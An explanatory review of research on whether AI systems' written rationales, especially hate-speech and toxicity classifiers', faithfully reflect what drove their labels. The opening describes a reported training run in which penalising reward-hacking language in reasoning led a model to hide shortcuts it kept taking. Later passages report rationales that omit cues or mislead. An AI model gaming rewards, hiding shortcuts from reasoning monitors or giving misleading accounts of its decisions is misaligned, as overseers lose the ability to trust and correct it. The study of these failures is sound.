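Trying to fix a bad rationale by training the model not to write it can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

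If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones quadrupled from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent. This suggests the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run that didn't feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

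The same thing could happen to the rationales of a harmful-content classifier. Suppose raters mark down any rationale that cites the author's ethnicity. The model can avoid the lower marks by ignoring ethnicity or by no longer mentioning it, and the raters can't tell which it has done. Scoring rationales for quoting the post and naming the protected group wouldn't help, because a rationale can do both and still omit the cue that changed the label. A developer who trains the model on raters' marks should also test it with planted cues before and after the training, to check whether the labels have improved or only the wording.

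Training can also reward a model for stating what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues tried this, but Zaman and Srivastava (2025) caution in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the tests resembled the training too closely to show whether the model would do the same in other situations.

### When leaving something out is not unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava mainly argue that researchers have read too much into missing cues. A model's answer depends on a huge number of small calculations, and a few sentences can't report them all. A rationale that omits a cue may still be accurate about what it does describe.

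Researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a planted cue changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the cue. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their tests, and in up to 60 per cent in one, so at least some of the reasoning that omitted the cue had helped to produce the answer.

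Another experiment separated the effect of the cue itself from the effect of the reasoning written under its influence. In the newspaper example, take the probability that the classifier labels the pensioner post "not hateful":

- No newspaper, original rationale: 0.30
- Newspaper, original rationale: 0.50
- No newspaper, new rationale: 0.45

The direct effect of the newspaper is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The indirect effect, which works through the rationale, is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The words "a light-hearted complaint about driving" therefore push the label towards "not hateful" even after the tester removes the newspaper. In the experiments with a professor's suggestion, all three small models showed such an indirect effect, so their reasoning helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the professor.

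This is a good reply to the view that such reasoning is only made up afterwards, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to predict the classifier's next label. An analyst who accepts the "light-hearted" rationale would wrongly expect the post to get the same label without the newspaper.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for many explanations of the same answer. When the cue was the professor's suggestion, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this to suggest that lack of space had kept the cue out of a single explanation. But even if each explanation had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent. For two other kinds of cue, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning it. A journalist normally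 sees one explanation, so the rate for a single attempt matters more, although asking several times is an easy way to look for influences that the first explanation left out.

Their automated judge was also poor at spotting mentions. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on explanations that contained no words from the cue, and their conclusions held.

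Omitting a cue is different from inventing a fact, and the loan explanations seem to have contained no false figures. But they went beyond omission by presenting the debt ratio as decisive in one case and unimportant in another.

The difficulty of the task may matter too. A model can often answer an easy question in one step, so the reasons it writes afterwards need not reflect how it reached the answer. On a hard problem, it may need to write out its working to reach the answer, and some researchers argue that such working is more trustworthy. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary working can leave out things that influenced the answer. For example, a model may need to write out a comparison of five documents to judge a claim, and still favour one because of its publisher without saying so. The argument for trusting the working is even weaker for hate-speech labels, since a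 model can often label a short post without writing any reasoning first.

### When a newsroom needs a faithful explanation

For a single fact-check, it may not matter how the model reached its answer if its argument is sound. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's rationales as arguments for a person to evaluate, and judging them by whether they help people make better decisions. In their medical example, a system presents the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and the doctor chooses.

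However, the paper also warns that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and calls usefulness a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a rationale is only an argument, because a reader who has checked an argument can act on it whatever produced it. The warning makes more sense for a reader who accepts the system's decision because of the rationale, without checking the argument. Many people will do that even when they can check. In the experiment with the fictional AI system Theta, most participants never clicked on a source.

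Checking also works only for what the rationale contains. The editor of a comments section could read the "light-hearted" rationale, look at the post and reasonably decide to publish it. But if the classifier lets insults through more often when they appear beside a respected newspaper's name, the pattern is unfair even though each decision may look defensible. The editor needs a faithful account, or some other test, to see the pattern. An analyst who uses the classifier on posts that nobody will read needs the same, because rationales about the wording alone won't help predict errors that depend on the newspaper's name.

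Faithfulness also matters when reporting on AI systems. A reporter may want to write that a platform's classifier flagged a post because it contained a particular slur. The reporter can quote the rationale as the explanation the classifier generated, but to say that the slur caused the decision, the reporter would need to show that changing the slur changes the label.

Newsrooms can run this kind of test without seeing inside the model. They can submit the same posts with different author names or outlets and count how many labels change in each direction. If labels changed about as often as the loan decisions did, they would need roughly 800 pairs of posts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift as small as 3.7 percentage points. A reporter who saw no pattern in 20 pairs would have learned very little about whether the classifier was fair.

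## Tests of whether toxicity explanations match the classification

Researchers have tested explanations of toxicity and hate-speech labels by changing the post itself, as well as details outside it such as a newspaper's name or an author's religion. They have also checked whether a model's later answers are consistent with the reasons it gave. These tests often expose explanations that don't fit the label, but an explanation can pass them all and still be unfaithful. The tests don't measure how explanations affect readers, and most of the models tested are now old or small.

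### Removing the highlighted words

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published about 20,000 labelled posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowdworkers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that justified the label, usually five or six words in a post of about 23.

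The researchers used these marks to measure plausibility, which they scored by how far a classifier's highlights overlapped with the human ones. For faithfulness they used two measures that need no human highlights. Write *x* for the post, *r* for the highlighted words and *m* for the classifier's score for the label it gave the full post. Then:

- Comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)
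- Sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "Pensioners are snails behind the wheel and cause half the crashes in this town" a score of 0.92 for hateful, and the explanation highlights "Pensioners" and "snails". Without those two words the score is 0.35, and with only those two words it is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so the highlighted words mattered a lot. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, which is a good result despite the name, because a low score means the highlighted words were nearly enough by themselves.

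The two measures detect different faults. If a post contains two insults and the highlights mark only one, the marked insult may be enough to produce the label, but removing it changes the score little because the other insult is still there. If the highlights mark "snails" and leave out "Pensioners", removing "snails" may lower the score sharply, but "snails" alone won't produce the label.

A highlight that covers the whole post would do well on both measures but be useless to a reader, so the number of words has to be limited. Mathew and colleagues used the top five words, chosen either from attention, the weights that a network gives to words as it processes them, or with LIME, which tests versions of the post with words missing. The table shows some of their results. The models marked "trained on highlights" learned from human highlights as well as the labels.

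| Classifier and highlighting method | Accuracy (%) | Match with human highlights (F1, 0–1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, LIME | 62.7 | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| BiRNN trained on highlights, attention | 62.9 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERT, attention | 69.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT trained on highlights, attention | 69.8 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT trained on highlights, LIME | 69.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

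The most accurate classifier, BERT trained on highlights, had the best comprehensiveness of any model when explained with LIME and the worst sufficiency when explained with attention, so these scores depend on the highlighting method as well as the classifier. Its highlights were also much less plausible than those of a less accurate model. Mathew and colleagues suggest that users might prefer a slightly less accurate model with much more plausible and faithful explanations. None of the models they tested quite fits this description, because the one with the most plausible highlights had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness.

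Comparing comprehensiveness between models is also risky. A score can't fall by more than its starting value, so the largest possible fall is smaller for a model that gives its labels lower scores.

Good highlights don't guarantee a correct label either. BERT relied on several of the words that people had marked in one antisemitic post, but labelled it offensive when they had labelled it hateful. The human labels may also be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose labels differed from HateXplain's on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found problems in 335, including posts labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. If the classifier was right about all 335, its accuracy would rise from 69 to 86 per cent. But the researchers didn't review the posts where the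 two labels matched, and some of those labels may be wrong too. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem because they use the classifier's own label.

Developers still use both measures, for example in *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech benchmark in several languages. Its final highlights combine words that mattered to the classifier with words chosen by a separate language model, Llama 3.1. The words Llama adds may help a reader understand the post, but they don't show what influenced the classification.

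### When an unreadable text keeps its label

Deleting words can leave text nobody would write, such as "are behind the wheel and cause half the crashes in this town". The classifier's score may then fall because the text is odd rather than because the missing words were hateful. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead replaces words with fluent alternatives. On HateXplain posts, its highlights scored 0.63, against 0.34 for LIME, on a measure where random highlights would score about 0.5. *LIME-LLM* attributes LIME's poor result to the nonsense left when a slur is deleted.

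Conversely, a model may keep its label even when there is no text left to read. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked three small language models whether 200 snippets of film reviews were positive or negative, and which phrases had mattered most. The researchers then masked the text a fifth at a time, starting with the most important words. Even with every word masked, the models changed their answer in only about 50 per cent of cases. Gemma-2B labelled every fully masked review negative, so its answer could not change for reviews it had already labelled negative. Only 19 per cent of Llama 3's responses mentioned that the review was missing.

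A toxicity classifier with the same tendency might label every unreadable post harmless. Masking enough words would then reverse all of its "toxic" labels and none of its "harmless" ones, regardless of how good the highlights were. Testers can allow for this by also removing the same number of random words. If removing two random words lowers the score for the pensioner post by 0.50, a fall of 0.57 from removing the two highlighted words is weak evidence that the classifier relied on those words in particular.

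The phrases the models named tended to match human highlights more closely than attention and other measures of the models' inner workings did. Randl and colleagues think the models were mostly imitating how a person would judge the text. If so, the phrases would be plausible, but readers could learn little from them about how the models reached their labels.

They had more success when they asked a model to change the text just enough to reverse its own label. Anyone can check such an edit by giving the new text back to the model. The two larger models reversed their label for at least 94 per cent of the film reviews, but for only 41 and 29 per cent of the food recall notices, which they had to classify by type of hazard. In some notices Llama replaced "salmonella" with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the label stayed the same.

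*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could edit a text to reverse its label. The tasks were classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that reversed the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched human highlights better but reversed the label less often, which made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

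Even an edit that changes the label may not show the reason for the original one. Putting "It is wrong to say that" in front of the pensioner post would probably make a classifier label it harmless, but the absence of those words isn't why the classifier flagged the post.

### Adding a word and reading the new rationale

Rationales are harder to test than highlights because they can refer to meanings that no single word expresses. One text in a collection of toxic language reads "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound". Each word is harmless on its own, but a rationale might correctly state that the sentence implies women don't belong in science. A tester can't delete that implication, as they could a highlighted word, to see whether the score falls.

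In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) added words to the text instead. If a new word changed the label and the new rationale didn't mention that word, they counted the rationale as unfaithful. In one example, a model labelled whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a man in a black suit. It first labelled the sentence as possibly but not necessarily true, with the rationale that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the label changed to contradiction, which makes sense because the man's suit was black. But the new rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

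Atanasova and colleagues used three collections of questions about inference and common sense, none of them about toxicity. In the worst result for each collection, they found an unfaithful rationale for 37, 52 and 59 per cent of the items. They tried up to 32 insertions per item and counted the item as a failure if any one of them failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often rationales are unfaithful. If each of 32 insertions had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing an unmentioned change, 48 per cent of items would fail (1 − 0.98³²). The researchers acknowledge that more attempts would find more failures.

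The test has other weaknesses, which matter for hate speech:

- The new text may be unnatural. The insertions included "semi-formal drummer" and "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes". A classifier might change its label for "Pensioners are semi-formal snails" simply because the sentence is strange.
- The new word may work indirectly, by making the model pay attention to another part of the text. A rationale about that other part could be accurate.
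- A rationale may express the new word's meaning in other words. If the tester adds "Some" before "pensioners", the rationale "The post does not generalise about all older people" reflects the change, but a search for "some" would miss it. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 items by hand and found no such paraphrases, but their models were small and wrote short, formulaic explanations.

They also replaced part of the original text with the model's own explanation to see whether the model would reach the same answer. This is close to measuring the sufficiency of a rationale. On questions about which of two sentences defies common sense, between 23 and 40 per cent of explanations failed. The method works only when an explanation resembles the text it explains. For example, the explanation "The post compares older people to a slow animal" is not hateful, so a good classifier should label it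 differently from the post.

### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by questioning the models about their reasons without changing the texts. They treated each explanation as an argument, following informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language.

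They took 1,024 texts from each of five collections: Civil Comments, which consists of readers' comments from news sites, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ImplicitToxicity and ToxiGen. Most of the texts were toxic. The four models were Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Ministral, a model with 8 billion. The questioning had three stages:

1. The model decides whether the text is toxic and lists its reasons. The prompt tells it that the reasons must not repeat each other and must be enough together.
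2. In a new conversation, the model sees the text and its own reasons. The researchers ask whether it needs any further reason based on the text, and separately whether it needs one based on outside information.
3. If the model called the text toxic, it sees one of its reasons at a time and has to decide whether it needs another. If it called the text non-toxic, it sees the list with one reason missing and gets the same question.

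At the second stage the model should answer no, since it was supposed to list all its reasons. At the third stage the right answer depends on the label. Mothilal and colleagues argue that one harmful feature is enough to make a text toxic, so each reason for a toxic label should be enough alone. A text is safe only if nothing in it is harmful, so leaving out any reason for a safe label should make the explanation incomplete.

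They scored the answers with six measures, each from 0 to 1. All six use the model's confidence, which here means the probability the model assigned to the words it generated.

- **Strength of support:** how confidently the model gave its reasons and, with much less weight, how closely they relate to the text.
- **Diversity of support:** how much the reasons differ from one another.
- **Unused internal information:** how confident and how new the extra reasons are when the model looks for more in the text.
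- **Unused external information:** the same for extra reasons from outside the text.
- **Reason sufficiency:** how firmly the model accepts a single reason as enough for a toxic label, without adding new ones.
- **Reason necessity:** how firmly the model recognises that a reason is missing from a non-toxic explanation, and supplies something like it.

The figures below are averages over the five collections. Low scores are better for unused information and high scores for everything else.

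| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diversity of support | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Unused internal information | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unused external information | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reason sufficiency | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reason necessity | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

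The largest model, Llama 70B, did best on unused information, although its score looks the worst because the scores cover only texts for which a model gave extra reasons. Llama 70B gave extra reasons from the text in about 5 per cent of cases, and Llama 8B in 88 per cent. If texts without extra reasons counted as 0, the scores for internal information would be about 0.03 for Llama 70B and 0.47 for Llama 8B.

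Llama 8B's outputs were also inconsistent. On average, it rated its reasons as sufficient for 53 per cent of the texts but produced new reasons for 88 per cent, so it must have done both for at least 41 per cent.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this. The prompt contained a question about whether the model needed another reason, then an instruction to provide "any additional reason(s) you have identified". A model could reasonably answer that it needed no more reasons and then mention some optional ones. For a crude, sexualised post about someone's daughter, Llama 70B answered that no further reason was required, then added four that "could be considered", including that the post might be a form of grooming. This isn't a strict contradiction, but it should worry a journalist, because asking the same tool again had produced a far more serious accusation about the same words.

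Some results for single reasons were stranger. One news comment called the businessman Eddie Lampert a "bastard" who should be "drawn and quartered", because the writer's spouse was about to lose a pension. Llama 8B rated the insult and violent language as insufficient to make the comment toxic, but rated a reason about the lost pension and the comment's critical tone as sufficient.

Llama 70B accepted a single reason as enough in only about 20 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for Llama 8B. Mothilal and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand toxicity, but a model can consistently hold that its reasons are enough together and not separately. In the parasites example, a post breaks the policy only if it both targets a protected group and dehumanises it, so neither fact is enough alone. Llama 70B may have scored low only because it didn't share the researchers' view of toxicity,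 which the prompt never explained.

Ministral's lead on reason necessity is also misleading, because it nearly always answered that more reasons were needed, whatever the label, which happens to be the right answer for non-toxic texts. When it saw its full list of reasons and had to look for more in the text, it answered that the list was enough only three times across all five collections. Ministral and Llama 3B also failed to answer many of the questions. When the researchers asked about outside information, more than half of their answers were irrelevant, such as a statement that the text was toxic.

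The measures can give a stock phrase a high confidence score just because it is predictable, so a high score doesn't mean the reasons are good. Mothilal and colleagues checked that the scores moved in the expected direction when they altered the reasons, but had no independent ratings to compare the scores with. They also asked each question only once, and the models generated answers with some randomness, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance. The measures require word probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

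### Why a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful

If a model first answers that its reasons are enough to support the label and later answers that they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. This contradiction is evidence against the explanation but not proof, because the model may have misinterpreted the later question.

Some explanations contradict the label so clearly that a reader can see it without questioning the model. In an example from *SMARTER* (2025), a Llama model explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then concluded, "Therefore, the post is labeled as 'Normal.'"

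Consistent answers about a rationale are weaker evidence that it matches the classification. If the word "Pensioners" alone determined a label but the rationale cites the comparison to snails, the model may still answer yes every time an editor asks whether the comparison is a good enough reason, because it can answer that question without any access to what caused the label.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the insertion test and most other tests of rationales compare a model's outputs with one another and don't measure how it produced them. A faithful explanation should be consistent, but a model could use one internal process for the label and a different one for a matching explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely,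 so passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass the others.

Another proposed test measures how much each word of the input contributes to the label and how much it contributes to the explanation. If "Pensioners" contributes most to the label but "snails" contributes most to the explanation, the two don't match. This test gets closer to the model's workings but, according to the paper that proposes it, still measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

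For an analyst, it may be more useful to test whether an explanation helps predict the model's next label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used language models as the predictors and found that explanations generally helped. But about 7 per cent of explanations from leading models, and 15 per cent from two very small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act, although anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing again.

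### What highlights reveal about errors on news comments

Explanations can also help developers find out why a classifier makes mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 94 per cent accurate, but so few comments were toxic that labelling every comment harmless would have been 92 per cent accurate. It wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments, which were 38 per cent of all the comments it flagged, and missed 120 toxic ones, which were 38 per cent of all the toxic comments.

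Dhara and Sheth looked at highlights from SHAP and from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the text changes gradually from blank to the full comment. In wrongly flagged comments, a single swear word or political term often got most of the weight. One such comment was a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoyed looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In toxic comments that the classifier missed, the weight was weak and spread over many words, which fits the comments' indirect hostility.

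These patterns are plausible, but the paper illustrates them with only a few comments and doesn't count how many of the 118 false alarms fit. SHAP also gave most weight to a few words in comments that the classifier correctly flagged, so an editor can't treat a single bright highlight as a sign of a mistake. Integrated Gradients could be hard to interpret. For one harmless comment, the three words it ranked highest were "away", "war" and "to".

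Dhara and Sheth didn't measure faithfulness either. A newsroom could measure it for its own comment filter by replacing the highlighted word in each false alarm with a neutral one and checking whether the label changes. Highlights might help comment editors find the relevant words faster, as tags did for Snapchat's moderators, but only this kind of check would show whether the highlighted word caused the mistake.

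*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged as toxic contained no offensive term. When the researchers asked GPT models to explain such errors, the answers were generic. One explanation was that "Can you read?" was toxic because the writer probably wanted to belittle someone's intelligence. The prompt had asked why the comment was toxic, which left little room to question the label. That explanation could fit almost any rude question, so it doesn't help an editor understand why the system flagged this one.

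People can sometimes tell from an explanation that the label is wrong. Annotators in *Explain the Flag* (2026) rated a hate-speech system's explanations separately for content and fluency. Explanations of wrong labels scored lower for content but were still acceptably fluent, and they tended to include irrelevant or excessive detail. Some also exaggerated how toxic the text was. An editor reviewing flagged comments therefore has good reason to reread a mild remark that comes with a long explanation.

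## Current models that give a reason with each harm label

Many of the classifiers in the toxicity tests learned what counts as toxic from labelled examples. Newer systems can instead take a written policy along with each post, generate reasoning about how the policy applies, and then give a label. An analyst can change what such a system looks for by editing a sentence of the policy. The analyst can also test the system's explanations in a new way, by changing the rule that a rationale cites and checking whether the label changes.

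### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes (120b and 20b). Both handle only text, and anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy. It has to infer the rules from thousands of posts that people labelled, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. The new models receive the policy and the content together. If the policy doesn't mention age, a post comparing pensioners to snails should pass, but if the analyst adds "age" to the list of protected characteristics, the label should change on the next run.

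The gpt-oss-safeguard models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. A model can receive that reward for a correct label even if its reason is poor. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that the company put no direct pressure on the reasoning during training. This avoids the risk of teaching a model to hide what it does by penalising its wording, but it also means OpenAI didn't directly train the reasoning to match the policy.

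The same report gives these results:

| | All policies right (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The first column understates how often the model judges a single policy correctly, because the test gave it several policies at once and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. With five policies and an independent 86 per cent chance of getting each one right, a model would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models.

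On the download page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI promises "increased trust in policy decisions" from access to the model's reasoning, but says the raw text is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. In the technical report, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. For example, the reasoning might state that the policy protects pensioners when the policy never mentions age. An analyst with the policy open could catch this, but a member of the public reading the reasoning in an article probably couldn't. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens, and neither the announcement nor the technical report includes tests of whether the reasoning is faithful or helps reviewers.

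The output a reviewer sees also depends on who built the tool. Groq, a company that hosts AI models, provides a sample prompt for the smaller model on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The prompt's answer format contains a violation score, a category and a rationale, in that order. The model reasons before it answers, but it generates this rationale after the label. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that adds an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A sample answer from Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, contains only a label and a category.

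### Comparable models from 2026

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety classifies images as well as text, accepts a custom policy, and lets users switch its reasoning on or off. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, report an average F1 of 0.85 on custom policies with or without reasoning. They recommend reasoning for audits, not for raising accuracy. They trained Nemotron partly on reasoning that a much larger model produced and another model shortened, and this reasoning doesn't necessarily describe how Nemotron reaches its own labels.

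*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that answers a yes/no question about a text or image with a score and gives no reason. To test whether it could apply unfamiliar rules, its developers had a language model rewrite harmless texts into pairs. One version might describe a beating and the other a kidnapping, and only the first should get a "yes" to a question about physical harm. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 per cent, so a model can follow a policy question quite well without giving a reason.

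Shieldstral did much worse on ordinary posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, including 1,000 chosen at random. Of the random posts, they judged 2.7 per cent harmful, while Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of its flags were correct. The researchers gave it Bluesky's whole policy rather than one short question, which may have contributed to the errors. Harmful posts are also so rare that even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

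General-purpose models did better with the same policy. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52, and GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. The random sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Detailed rules and exceptions had a clearer effect, roughly halving the share of posts the models flagged.

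Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to label posts that Bluesky had already moderated and briefly justify each label with excerpts from the policy. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. The rules it cited were more similar to those cited by Qwen 3.5, another open model, when the two chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they chose different ones (0.58). For a crude sexual insult aimed at Christ and the reader, Gemma 4 cited the attack on Christians' feelings and chose "intolerance", while Qwen 3.5 cited the crude language and chose "rude".

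Two of the researchers then judged which model had better support for its label in each disagreement. Their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rationale can therefore include a real quotation from the policy and still support a label that a careful colleague would reject. The citations also can't show which rules affected the labels, because an exception might stop a model from flagging hundreds of posts without appearing in any justification.

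### Asking for the reason before the label

A tool can get a reason and a label from an ordinary language model by specifying the answer's format. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) did this in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Their prompt contained 48 example posts, each followed by an answer in the form `{"reason": ..., "label": ...}`, and then the new post. The model copied this format, so it wrote the reason before the label.

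They tested it on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, of which they had labelled 1,202 harmful. "Harmful" here included spam and negative emotion as well as toxic language. The published rates work out as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | False alarms | Harmful posts missed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 403 | 197 | 80.0 |
| Reasons and labels | 34 | 240 | 90.9 |

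This improvement is large, but it may not have come from the model's own reasons. The second prompt both gave the model 48 reasons to read and required it to write one. The reasons in the examples may have been enough to teach it how to apply the labels. A third prompt, with reasons in the examples but only a label in the answer, could have separated the two effects. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't assess whether the generated explanations were faithful.

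Another weakness of the examples is that DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, wrote their reasons after the researchers had given it the correct labels. All 48 reasons in Llama's prompt therefore justified a known answer instead of showing how to work one out.

Asking for the reason first also doesn't guarantee that the label depends on it. The model still has the post as input when it generates the label, so it can base the label on the post and ignore the reason. The reason and the label may agree only because both depend on the same post. For example, if the word "Pensioners" pushes the model towards "hateful", it may produce a reason about snails and then the label "hateful", even though it would have chosen that label after any reason.

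Some evidence suggests that this happens in safety classifiers. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on the same chatbot conversations, once to reason before labelling and once only to label. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. When a reasoning model generated its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5 per cent of inputs. Na could also predict the verdict from the model's internal state near the start of the reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) repeated the regeneration test with a model that also handles images. New reasoning changed 2.5 per cent of the verdicts on text and 7.8 per cent of those on images.

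Na suggests that the reasoning may largely justify a verdict the model has already reached, but the resampling alone can't establish this. If a model argues every time that a post is harmful, the label will stay the same whether or not it depends on the argument. A more revealing test would be to give the model a reason for the opposite label and check whether it keeps the original one. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced models' reasoning with dots on other tasks, many more answers changed, so the influence of reasoning probably varies by model and task.

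*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a rationale should apply the supplied policy and that the label should follow from the rationale. These are sensible minimum requirements, and an editor can check both by reading. But a rationale could meet them and still omit a cue that would have changed the label.

### How people and models grade rationales

Developers need large numbers of rationales to train and test these systems, and writing them by hand is slow. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, used models for most of the work. Their collection has 1,630 images with captions, 659 of them harmful only because of how the image and caption combine. In one, the words "look like a million bucks" appear over a machine with $100 bills coming out of it, which hints at counterfeiting. The researchers produced the rationales in four steps:

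1. Three models each received the image, the correct label and the type of harm, with an instruction to write reasoning that fits the label.
2. The researchers discarded any rationale that ended with a different label.
3. A fourth model merged the remaining ones into a single rationale.
4. Two people reviewed 330 of the merged rationales. They checked whether each one named the right target, explained how image and text combined, and was coherent.

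The two reviewers' agreement was 0.86 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the model-written rationales in the same reviewed subset, giving them an average of 9.14 out of 10 for connecting the image with the text and 9.34 for coherence. Because both checks covered only that subset, these figures are weak evidence about the rationales that nobody reviewed.

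The grades measure how well the text reads and how closely it matches the reasons people would give. They are no evidence of faithfulness, because the three models had to justify a label they hadn't produced.

Saha and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini compare the rationales of six open models with the human-checked ones. The models nearly always described the image and the words accurately, but their explanations of why the combination was harmful were adequate in only 52 to 76 per cent of cases. One model correctly described the image and the words in the money machine example but still labelled the picture benign.

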